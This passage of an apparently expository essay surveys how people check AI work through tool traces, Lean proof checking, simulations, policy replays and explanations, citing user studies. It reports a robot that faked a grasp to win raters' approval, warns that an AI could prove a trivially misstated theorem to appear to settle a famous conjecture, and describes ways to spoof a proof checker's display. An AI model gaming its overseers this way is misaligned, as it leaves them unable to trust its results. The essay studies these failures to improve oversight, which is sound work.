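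In Law and colleagues' system, the manager can point at the 31.3% and read the steps behind it. The system selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% of visitors filled a cart and 36% started to pay, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all those visitors. Among those who filled a cart, 46.5% left without starting to pay (31.3 ÷ 67.3), which the manager might find much more alarming.

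The chatbot does the analysis with a fixed set of tools, such as one for selecting visits by country, and these steps come from each tool's record of what it did and found. This makes them more trustworthy than a summary the chatbot writes from memory, though the chatbot still chooses which part of the record to attach to each claim.

Law and colleagues tested the idea in two online experiments with 90 people each. In the first, every claim was correct, and people who could see the steps rated the claims as more accurate than people who got no explanation did. In the second, the researchers planted errors in some claims, and people who could see the steps rated those claims as less accurate than people who saw code or no explanation did. This suggests that the steps did not simply make every claim more convincing. However, the experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, and a manager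 who has some doubts about a number may still act on it.

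## Proof assistants: the machine checks the proof, people check the statement

A plot can expose a correlation that rests on one snowy week, because that week's point lies far from the rest, but a mathematical proof can fail by an amount too small to see. In a well-known puzzle, an 8-by-8 square is cut into two right-angled triangles with short sides of 3 and 8, and two four-sided pieces with parallel sides of 3 and 5. The pieces seem to fit together into a 5-by-13 rectangle, but the square has an area of 64 and the rectangle has an area of 65.

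The pieces don't quite fit. The long side of each triangle rises 3 units over a distance of 8, a slope of 0.375. The sloping side of each four-sided piece rises 2 over a distance of 5, a slope of 0.4. These directions differ by just over one degree, so the sides look like a single straight line, the rectangle's diagonal, but they enclose a gap of exactly 1 square unit. If the units are centimetres, the gap is 14 cm long but nowhere wider than about 1.2 mm, and a pencil outline can easily hide it.

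The slopes would be equal only if 3 × 5 equalled 2 × 8, but the products are 15 and 16, so the slopes differ. People distrust this picture because they know that 64 isn't 65, but a picture that supports an AI's new theorem may not contain such an obvious contradiction.

### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is software that checks mathematical proofs step by step, without relying on how anything looks. Using one involves roughly four steps:

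1. A person or an AI states the theorem in a formal language, which has exact rules for what each expression means.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in the same language, often with the help of programs that search for the next step.
3. The software expands the proof into basic steps, each of which has to follow a fixed rule of logic. One such rule allows the conclusion "Q" once "P" and "if P, then Q" are both established.
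4. A small program called the *kernel* checks every basic step, and rejects the proof if a single one breaks the rules.

Only the kernel has to be right. The programs that search for a proof can be complicated and unreliable, since the kernel will reject their mistakes. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, gives the size of that proof assistant's kernel as about 400 lines of code, and a specialist can study that much. Most of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, was done in HOL Light. Nobody could read every basic step of that proof, because its main text expanded into about 1.3 billion of them, according to Adams in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*.

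Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) divides the overseer's problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is about whether the proof follows the rules, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is about whether the formal statement means what people claim it means. No machine can check this, because the intended meaning is an idea in people's heads. Someone has to read the statement, every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, and any *axioms* (assumptions that the proof takes for granted), but nobody has to read the proof itself.

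In this arrangement, the proof is the output and the formal statement is its rendering. The statement leaves out the entire argument, but an overseer who only has to decide whether to accept the theorem doesn't need the argument once a sound kernel has checked it. The overseer also doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Lean, which dates from 2013, is mathematicians' favourite proof assistant. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

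### One wrong symbol

Here is how someone might state in Lean that there are infinitely many prime numbers:

```
theorem infinitely_many_primes :
  ∀ n : ℕ,
  ∃ p : ℕ,
  p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

| Line | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `theorem infinitely_many_primes :` | Names the theorem, with no effect on its meaning |
| `∀ n : ℕ,` | For every whole number n, starting from 0, |
| `∃ p : ℕ,` | there is a whole number p |
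| `p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p` | that is larger than n and is prime. |

For any number, there is a larger prime, so there are infinitely many primes. The proof would come after this statement but is omitted here.

Now suppose that an AI writes the last line with an arrow, which means "if ... then", in place of the symbol for "and":

```
  p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

The theorem now states that for every n there is a number p such that, if p is larger than n, then p is prime. This sounds similar but is trivial to prove, because p can be 2 every time. Since 2 is prime, "if 2 is larger than n, then 2 is prime" is true for every n. The complete proof is one short line:

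```
fun n => ⟨2, fun _ => Nat.prime_two⟩
```

The kernel would correctly accept this proof, because the statement is true. But the statement would still be true if 2 were the only prime number. The name `infinitely_many_primes` is therefore no more informative than the label "Encryption" on a box that encrypts nothing. Program specifications can also accept too much, and the same remedy could help a non-expert here, which is to show a case that the statement wrongly allows. "This would hold even if 2 were the only prime" is much easier to judge than the difference between `∧` and `→`.

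A statement can also claim too much. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are whole numbers and n is at least 3. But whole numbers in Lean start from 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the theorem needs the extra condition that a, b and c are positive. Without it, the statement is false and easy to disprove. An AI asked to prove or disprove it could return a valid disproof that has nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

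### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping.

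The statement takes up two lines in Mathlib. It lists three conditions on a complex number *s*, followed by a conclusion:

| Part of the statement | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | First condition: the zeta function is zero at *s* |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | Second condition: *s* is not a negative even number, such as −2 or −4 |
| `s ≠ 1` | Third condition: *s* is not 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | Conclusion: *s* has a real part of ½ |

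Eight days before the release, Xena's post had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four and certified the proof as correct:

| Question | Who or what checked it |
| --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
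| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove this statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some by outside contributors, accepted the exported proof |

People answered the first question by reading. Programs did most of the work on the other three.

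Lean's developers launched comparator, one of the two comparison tools, in June 2026 to judge proofs without trusting whoever wrote them. It takes a *challenge*, which contains the statement with a placeholder where the proof should be, and a *solution*, which contains the finished proof. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge and uses no unapproved axioms, then has the proof rechecked. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote a challenge that used only Mathlib. Without such a comparison, someone would have to check that nothing in 17 million lines had changed the meaning of `riemannZeta` or another part of the statement.

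The axiom check matters because an author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. The checker con-leche, for example, checked about 1.47 million definitions, theorems and other declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

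Using several checkers reduces the risk that a bug in one of them lets a false proof through. Adams notes that almost every theorem prover has had a version that could prove false statements. One such bug, in the proof assistant Coq, involved types with more than 255 constructors (the basic ways of building an object of that type). Xena's post mentions a bug of this kind in Lean too. For the Riemann hypothesis, two of the checkers came with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained only data, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

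Most people still can't judge the statement fully. The clinic manager can follow the conditions on *s*, but would have to take somebody's word that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Even specialists rely on each other. Sutherland's exported challenge, which contains the hypothesis and four related statements, includes 51,692 declarations, because each definition depends on others. But mathematicians vetted these definitions for general use before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit it.

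### How statements go wrong

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that Loeffler's first version of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis mistakenly left out the condition that *s* is not 1. The zeta function normally has no value at 1, but in Lean it is easier to give a function some value everywhere, even a meaningless one. Many proof assistants define 1/0 as 0 for the same reason. Loeffler had not chosen the zeta function's value at 1. It followed from earlier choices, and nobody knew what it was.

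The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if the meaningless value happened to be 0, *s* = 1 would be a counterexample, because its real part is 1 rather than ½. The formal "Riemann hypothesis" would then be false for a reason of no mathematical interest. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the value is about −0.98, so the first version had been right by luck. They warn that an AI could exploit such an oversight and appear to settle a famous conjecture by proving or disproving something much easier.

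Something similar happened with problem 124 on a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is whether sums of distinct powers of certain numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, can produce every sufficiently large whole number. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean that they can. But the statement it proved counted 1 as a power of each number, since 3⁰ = 1, which makes the problem much easier. In 1996, Erdős and three colleagues had also conjectured a harder version that excludes the smallest powers, and Aristotle's proof didn't settle it. Erdős's later papers leave some doubt about which version he meant, and checking the proof can't resolve that doubt.

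A formal proof may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena's post, 290 theorems came with such code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" beside the conjecture's name could easily assume that a machine had checked the whole result.

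Specifications for programs have the same weakness. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming exercises. Each exercise had two versions of the condition that a correct result must meet, one in logical terms and one that a computer can run on test cases. The researchers then proved, for every exercise, that the two versions agree on all valid inputs.

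An expert review of 300 of these exercises found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove that the programs met their specifications revealed one more. In nine of the 21, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed was valid even though both were wrong.

Trying to prove a statement can expose errors in it, though. When Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the two versions agreed, they found errors in 31 of the 3,037 exercises, all of which had passed both the test cases and a review by AI models. These were short exercises with worked examples, whereas the clinic's booking system has no complete set of examples, and its specification would depend on many decisions the manager has never put into words.

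Some theorems and conjectures take thousands of lines just to state. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, depends on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of it, but according to Xena's post, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

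The post argues that the best evidence for this statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. This argument is weaker for definitions that are too broad. If the description of one item on the list fit many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

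Even identically worded statements can mean different things. On 25 November 2026, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of the Riemann proof with only about 76,000 lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that its statements match the original word for word but use a different version of Mathlib, where some of the underlying definitions have changed. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same, but had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

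### When the screen shows a different theorem

People read characters on a screen, while the kernel works with an internal structure that those characters represent. Pollack warned that readers cannot believe anything the checker reports unless they understand how the two correspond. Even when the kernel is correct, a misleading display of the theorem can leave readers wrong about what was proved.

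Adams gives an example in which HOL Light displays this theorem:

```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

In HOL Light's notation, `?x` means "there is an x" and `!y` means "for every y", so the line seems to state that there is a number equal to every number, which is absurd. But the kernel's result is correct. Adams had created a variable named `!y. y`, including the punctuation and the space. The theorem actually states only that some number *x* equals that variable, which is trivially true.

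The same trick could make a trivial theorem look like an important one. Adams points out that a clumsy program for generating proofs might also invent such names by accident. Another of Adams's examples is worse, because it makes the kernel itself accept a false statement. The code changes a single letter in memory, so that the name of the constant "true" becomes "F", the symbol for "false". While the two share a name, the kernel accepts the proof of "true" as a proof of "false". The code then changes the letter back and leaves no trace.

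Adams also planted a flaw in the paper itself, doctoring an early code sample, presented as a typical piece of the Kepler proof, so that it proved a false theorem. Adams reveals this several pages later and challenges readers to work out how it was done. The paper doesn't say how many people noticed, but it shows anyone who skimmed past the sample how easy such a flaw is to miss.

Wiedijk named this kind of failure after Pollack in *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012). A system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back every formula it displays. HOL Light fails this test in the example because it would read the displayed text back as the absurd statement about all numbers. Adams responded with HOL Zero, a proof assistant designed to display formulas unambiguously, for instance by adding labels where two readings would otherwise be possible.

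A system can read a formula back correctly even if it displayed the formula wrongly. In a message that Ken K. (2017) quotes, Adams describes a system that displays "true" as "false" and reads "false" back as "true". It would pass Wiedijk's test but mislead readers. Comparator avoids part of this problem by comparing the internal structures of the challenge and the solution, regardless of how the solution is displayed. People still have to read the challenge, but it is short and needs no notation from the AI's code.

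### Viewers for proofs and statements

Several tools make Lean proofs easier to look at. ProofWidgets lets Lean users build interactive displays, such as diagrams of the objects in a proof, and show them beside the code. Paperproof draws the proof itself as a diagram, showing how each step leads from the known facts towards the conclusion. Both can help people who write or study Lean proofs, but neither seems to have been tested on people who can't read Lean.

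Even if these diagrams worked well for such people, they would mostly explain the proof, which the kernel has already checked. A diagram might still be a useful warning. If an AI claimed to have settled a famous problem and the diagram had only two boxes, a non-expert would have good reason to ask an expert whether the statement was right. But a long proof wouldn't show that the statement was right, since an AI can take many unnecessary steps to prove something trivial.

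An overseer would gain more from a viewer for the statement. *The Twenty Lines* is an interactive web page that shows the statements of the Riemann hypothesis and the four related theorems in Alpöge's release. Readers can remove a condition from a statement and see what goes wrong. Without the condition about negative even numbers, for example, *s* = −2 becomes a counterexample, because the zeta function is zero there and the real part of −2 isn't ½. Lean has checked each of the page's claims about what a condition does.

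This applies the idea of a distinguishing input to a theorem. A concrete case separates the right statement from a wrong one, so the reader doesn't need to learn the notation. The page is limited because removing conditions shows only what the existing ones do. Loeffler's mistake was a missing condition, and it took two mathematicians to think of the case *s* = 1. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study had the same difficulty with steps the AI had left out. Nobody has measured whether readers of *The Twenty Lines* get better at spotting a wrong statement.

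### Accepting a theorem without understanding it

A proof assistant lets people accept a theorem without reading its proof, but mathematicians usually want a proof to give them understanding too. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

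Proof-checking tools don't measure whether people can understand a proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems accepts any solution that passes the checking tool comparator, and explicitly doesn't assess whether the code is readable. This makes sense for a test of correctness, but it means an AI can get a perfect score with proofs that nobody learns anything from.

How well an overseer needs to understand a proof depends on their purpose. An engineer who uses a theorem to show that a program is safe may only need to know that the theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to know why the proof works, and so does anyone who suspects that the formal statement does not capture the original question.

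Understanding a proof also takes much longer than checking it by computer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all four of his computer checks had finished without errors by 21 November, one day after the release. He also used three AI systems to write a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical style. By the next day, the draft was 265 pages. It derived the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality and reduced that inequality to thirteen claims. It didn't fully prove any of the thirteen, although the kernel had already accepted the complete proof.

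## Simulations and replays of plans

Unlike a proved theorem, a sensible plan can still fail if the world doesn't respond as expected. Suppose the clinic manager asks an AI system for a new timetable, and it gives a physiotherapist 16 appointments a day, one every half hour. The manager can read the timetable easily, but it doesn't show how full the waiting room will be at four o'clock. A simulation of the day, with a dot for each patient, could show this.

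Making a plan visible takes roughly four steps:

1. Someone builds a model of the world, which is a program that calculates what happens after each action.
2. The computer carries out the plan in this model.
3. It records the path, meaning the sequence of situations and actions.
4. It replays the path as a video or diagram, either in full or as a few selected moments.

The same steps work for an AI that has no written plan. A robot or a game-playing program often follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. A neural-network policy is a huge set of numbers, so people mostly judge it by watching what it does.

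Each replay shows only one path, so it can miss rare failures, just as a software demonstration can. A simulator can run thousands of paths, including ones too dangerous to try in reality, but then someone has to decide which ones a person should watch.

### Short clips and a fake grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used replays to train AI systems as well as to judge them. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn a high score, called a reward. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but most people can recognise one. The researchers therefore let people's judgements define the reward:

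1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the computer cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recording.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment.
4. The policy trains to earn more of the predicted reward, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

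If the predicted rewards in clips A and B add up to R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

For totals of 2 and 1, this gives 73%. If people keep choosing B, training lowers the reward for what happens in A and raises it for what happens in B.

Contractors usually took three to five seconds to make a comparison. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. This was an early success for judging by eye, because nobody had to know how the robot should move its joints.

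OpenAI's announcement of the work also described a failure. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The video accurately showed the camera's view, but from that angle a real grasp and a fake one looked alike. Because the robot was trained on people's approval, the fake grasp earned as much reward as a real one would have. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A second camera at the side would probably have worked too.

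### Choosing which moments to show

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and mainly showed people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This resembles the search for distinguishing inputs, but it made the results worse on some tasks. Someone deciding whether to accept a finished policy instead needs clips that show how it behaves when its choices matter.

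Dan Amir and Ofra Amir proposed a method for this in 2018, called HIGHLIGHTS. It relies on a quantity that many reinforcement learning systems already calculate. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

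Here are two situations for a self-driving car, with invented values:

| Situation | Q for keeping going | Q for braking | Q for changing lanes | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The road is empty | 50 | 46 | 49 | 50 − 46 = 4 |
| The car in front brakes hard | −20 | 40 | 48 | 48 − (−20) = 68 |

HIGHLIGHTS would show the moment behind the braking car first because the wrong action there causes a crash, whereas even the worst action on the empty road does little harm.

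*From Actions to Words* (2025) explains how the method builds a summary as the simulation runs. The program keeps the most important situations so far, along with the moments just before and after each one. When a more important situation comes up, it replaces the least important one. The summary might end up with several nearly identical clips, so a variant compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever is more important.

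*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) summarises a user study by Amir and Amir in which people watched clips of three agents playing the video game Pacman, each trained for a different length of time. People judged the agents' relative skill better from HIGHLIGHTS than from other kinds of summary. But the paper points out that such studies mostly measured how skilled an agent seemed. A manager could know which of three robots is the most skilled without knowing whether it has a dangerous habit.

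*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared HIGHLIGHTS with situations picked at random from the agent's recorded runs. Some participants also saw charts of how much each part of the reward contributed to a decision. These charts were more useful than HIGHLIGHTS for working out an agent's priorities, but HIGHLIGHTS also helped when the agents' priorities were similar. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) had people look for an agent's faults, a task closer to an overseer's. Its tool, ASQ-IT, lets users describe the behaviour they want to see and then plays matching clips. The paper reports that this helped people identify faulty behaviour.

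A user with ASQ-IT can search for a danger that the agent doesn't recognise. HIGHLIGHTS is likely to leave it out, because it scores the importance of clips using Q-values, which are the agent's own estimates. If training never penalised driving close to cyclists, the Q-values for squeezing past a cyclist and for leaving plenty of room will be almost the same. The clip will then get a low importance score and won't appear in the summary, although most people would be alarmed by it.

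The formula can also overrate ordinary moments. On a narrow bridge, the agent could always steer into the river, so every second of the crossing looks important. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) mentions two alternatives. One compares the agent's preferred action with its second choice, which would solve the bridge problem. The other samples situations according to how often the agent meets them, which gives a fairer picture of typical behaviour but would include a lot of empty road.

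### Judging rules instead of replays

Clips can't show everything a policy might do, so some researchers prefer to give people the rules that limit it. They often write these rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when, such as "reach the flag within 30 steps and never stand next to a red player". Many papers describe such rules as easy to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made such claims, none of which had tested them on anyone other than the authors.

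Siu and colleagues, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, then ran their own test with 62 people. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The task involved a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue side had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules for blue's movements, then chose one of three answers:

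- Every plan that obeys the rules wins.
- No plan can obey the rules.
- Some plans that obey the rules lose.

Each person judged 30 cases and earned $0.67 for every correct answer, on top of a fixed $5 and a possible bonus of $25. They averaged 13.6 correct answers (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%. But every plan won in half of the cases, so a person who always gave that answer would have scored about 50% without reading any rules.

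The rules appeared as a formula, indented English text, or a decision tree, which is a diagram that branches at each condition. People liked the English text best, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main difficulty.

Participants leaned towards approving. They were right more often than wrong when every plan won, but the reverse was true when some plans lost. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. A manager who approves a policy after one successful replay makes the same mistake.

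People who knew formal methods did somewhat better than the others, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Among all participants, confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers.

Siu and colleagues recommended showing example runs alongside the rules. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, had people draw the examples themselves. Each of the 55 participants judged ten cases with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. People in two of the groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a set of rules before approving it, or one losing path that obeyed it before rejecting it.

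| Group | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Drew no paths | 62% |
| Drew paths | 66% |
| Drew paths, and software checked that each one obeyed the rules | 67% |

The average was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. The analysis included about 15 people per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A weakness of the exercise is that someone who can't think of the losing path can still draw three winning ones and approve. Having a computer search for a losing path and replay it, as a model checker does with a counterexample, might help more.

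Some tools already work with examples instead of formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes *STL Debugger*, which can plot or animate runs that fit a formula so that whoever wrote it can see where it differs from what they meant. The researchers, who had backgrounds in logic, found it useful for correcting their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies TiCoder's approach to behaviour over time, so the user doesn't need to read a formula. To specify how a robot should fetch and deliver objects, the user labels example runs as right or wrong, and each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it.

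Judging a single run seems to be easier than judging everything a rule allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people decided whether one run obeyed a formula, and its participants were right more often. However, these participants had all studied this kind of logic and chose between two answers instead of three.

### Approving an agent's plan before it acts

AI agents can also write their plans in ordinary English and ask for approval before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review such plans. Its 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The agent acted in a simulated environment, so no real money moved. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some neither.

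The researchers rated three of the agent's plans as flawed and three as fully correct. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. These are the results for the 63 people who could change nothing:

| Task | Agent's plan | People who distrusted the plan | Runs that ended correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 11% | 0% |
| Check and pay a credit card | Flawed | 21% | 78% |
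| Book a television repair | Flawed | 10% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 6% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | Correct | 13% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, so reading the plans hardly helped them tell the two apart. If distrust counts as rejection, these percentages are the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and d′ is less than 0.1.

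This is a little unfair to the participants, since the flawed credit card plan usually led to the right outcome anyway. But the currency plan never did, because it put both trades into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. The tutorial had explained this limit, but a plan that includes both trades looks complete.

The missing trade was easier to notice once the agent had acted. Of these 63 people, 48% distrusted the execution of the currency task, while only 11% had distrusted the plan. A dry run in a simulator could give overseers the same advantage before the agent moves any money. Even so, about half of the participants trusted the outcome, which was wrong every time.

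The trip to Japan went wrong in the opposite way. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried the plan out. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the plan. When people could correct the agent's actions but not its plan, 23% of runs ended correctly, compared with 6% when they could change neither.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. The currency plan improved slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on the researchers' five-point scale, but all three correct plans got worse on average. On the alarm task, correct outcomes fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not the later actions. Today's models would probably write fewer flawed plans, so people would have fewer mistakes to fix and their edits would more often risk making a good plan worse.

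### What a simulation takes for granted

Courts have dealt with persuasive replays for decades. Norris (2012), in *New Voices*, describes an experiment that Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn published in 1997. Mock jurors decided whether a person who died had slipped or jumped from the roof of a building. The body lay either 5 to 10 feet or 20 to 25 feet from the building, and some jurors also saw a computer animation of the fall.

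Jurors judged more accurately when the animation fitted the physical evidence, but when it contradicted the evidence, a significant number accepted the implausible claim that a person who slipped could land 20 to 25 feet away. By a rough calculation, someone who goes over the edge of a 15-metre roof at one metre per second, a slow walk, falls for about 1.75 seconds and lands about 6 feet from the wall. To land 20 to 25 feet away, the person would have to leave the roof at about 3.5 to 4.3 metres per second, which is running speed.

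The viewpoint matters too. In an experiment of Norris's own, people assigned blame for a road accident very differently depending on whether they saw it from above or from inside a car. A replay can also make a failure seem easier to foresee than it was. A manager who watches a replay of a disastrous day at the clinic might wrongly conclude that anyone would have predicted it. The University of Illinois reports a study of 117 students in which animated re-creations could double this hindsight bias.

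*The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making* (Norris, 2014) warns that mock jurors aren't accountable for their verdicts and that a real trial includes a lot of other evidence. The clinic manager is accountable for the timetable but may have little evidence about it apart from the simulation.

*Seeing is believing; or is it?* (Bennett, Leibman and Fetter, 1999) distinguishes an animation, which only illustrates, from a simulation, which also calculates what happens from rules such as the laws of physics. An animator can draw a slip that ends 25 feet from a wall, but a simulation with the right equations and a realistic starting speed won't produce one. A simulation is therefore better evidence, but it tests a plan only against the assumptions built into the simulation.

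The clinic's timetable shows how much one assumption can matter. Suppose the simulator gives every treatment its average length of 30 minutes. The appointments are 30 minutes apart, so nobody waits and the waiting room looks calm all day. Now suppose that half of the treatments take 20 minutes and half take 40, in random order. The average is still 30, but if everyone arrives on time, each patient's wait depends on the one before:

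next patient's wait = this patient's wait + length of this treatment − 30,

or zero if the result is negative. A long treatment delays everyone after it, while the time saved by a short one is lost if the next patient hasn't arrived yet. The average waits grow during the day:

| Patient | Average wait if every treatment takes 30 minutes | Average wait if treatments take 20 or 40 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
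| 1st | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 2nd | 0 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 4th | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 8th | 0 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 16th | 0 minutes | 26 minutes |

Both simulations would follow the timetable exactly, and both replays would look realistic. The manager couldn't tell from watching the replay without a queue that its simulation left out the variation that caused the queue in the other.

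Errors in a simulator matter even more when an AI uses it to search for the best plan. Suppose the AI tries 100 timetables that are all equally good, and the simulator's estimates of the average wait contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The top-ranked timetable will look about 12.5 minutes better than it is, because the AI has in effect picked the one with the most favorable error. Someone could catch this by testing the winner in a second simulator with different assumptions, or by trying it for a week with a few patients.

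According to Bennett and colleagues, the highest court in Massachusetts admits a simulation as evidence only if the computer works properly, scientists in the relevant field generally accept the program, and the inputs and equations are complete and accurate enough. The party presenting the simulation must also disclose those inputs and equations so that the other side can challenge them.

An AI could similarly give the manager a plain-language list of its simulator's assumptions. The manager can't check the equations, but would know at once that "every treatment lasts exactly 30 minutes" is false, and could ask for another run using the treatment times from last month's records.

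## Explanations and displays of reasoning

AI systems give reasons for their answers, often unprompted. In many experiments, people who saw reasons became more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. A bad reason should help people spot a bad answer, just as a list of assumptions lets the clinic manager reject the simulation if even one of them is false.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers alike

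In a well-known 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of texts or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result. Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, even if a human had written the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone. Researchers call accepting an AI's wrong answer *overreliance*.

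Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found much the same with a chatbot's answers. Each of 308 people answered eight hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They first saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. If disagreeing with the AI counts as rejecting its answer, the results give a detection rate, a false alarm rate and a d′:

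| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
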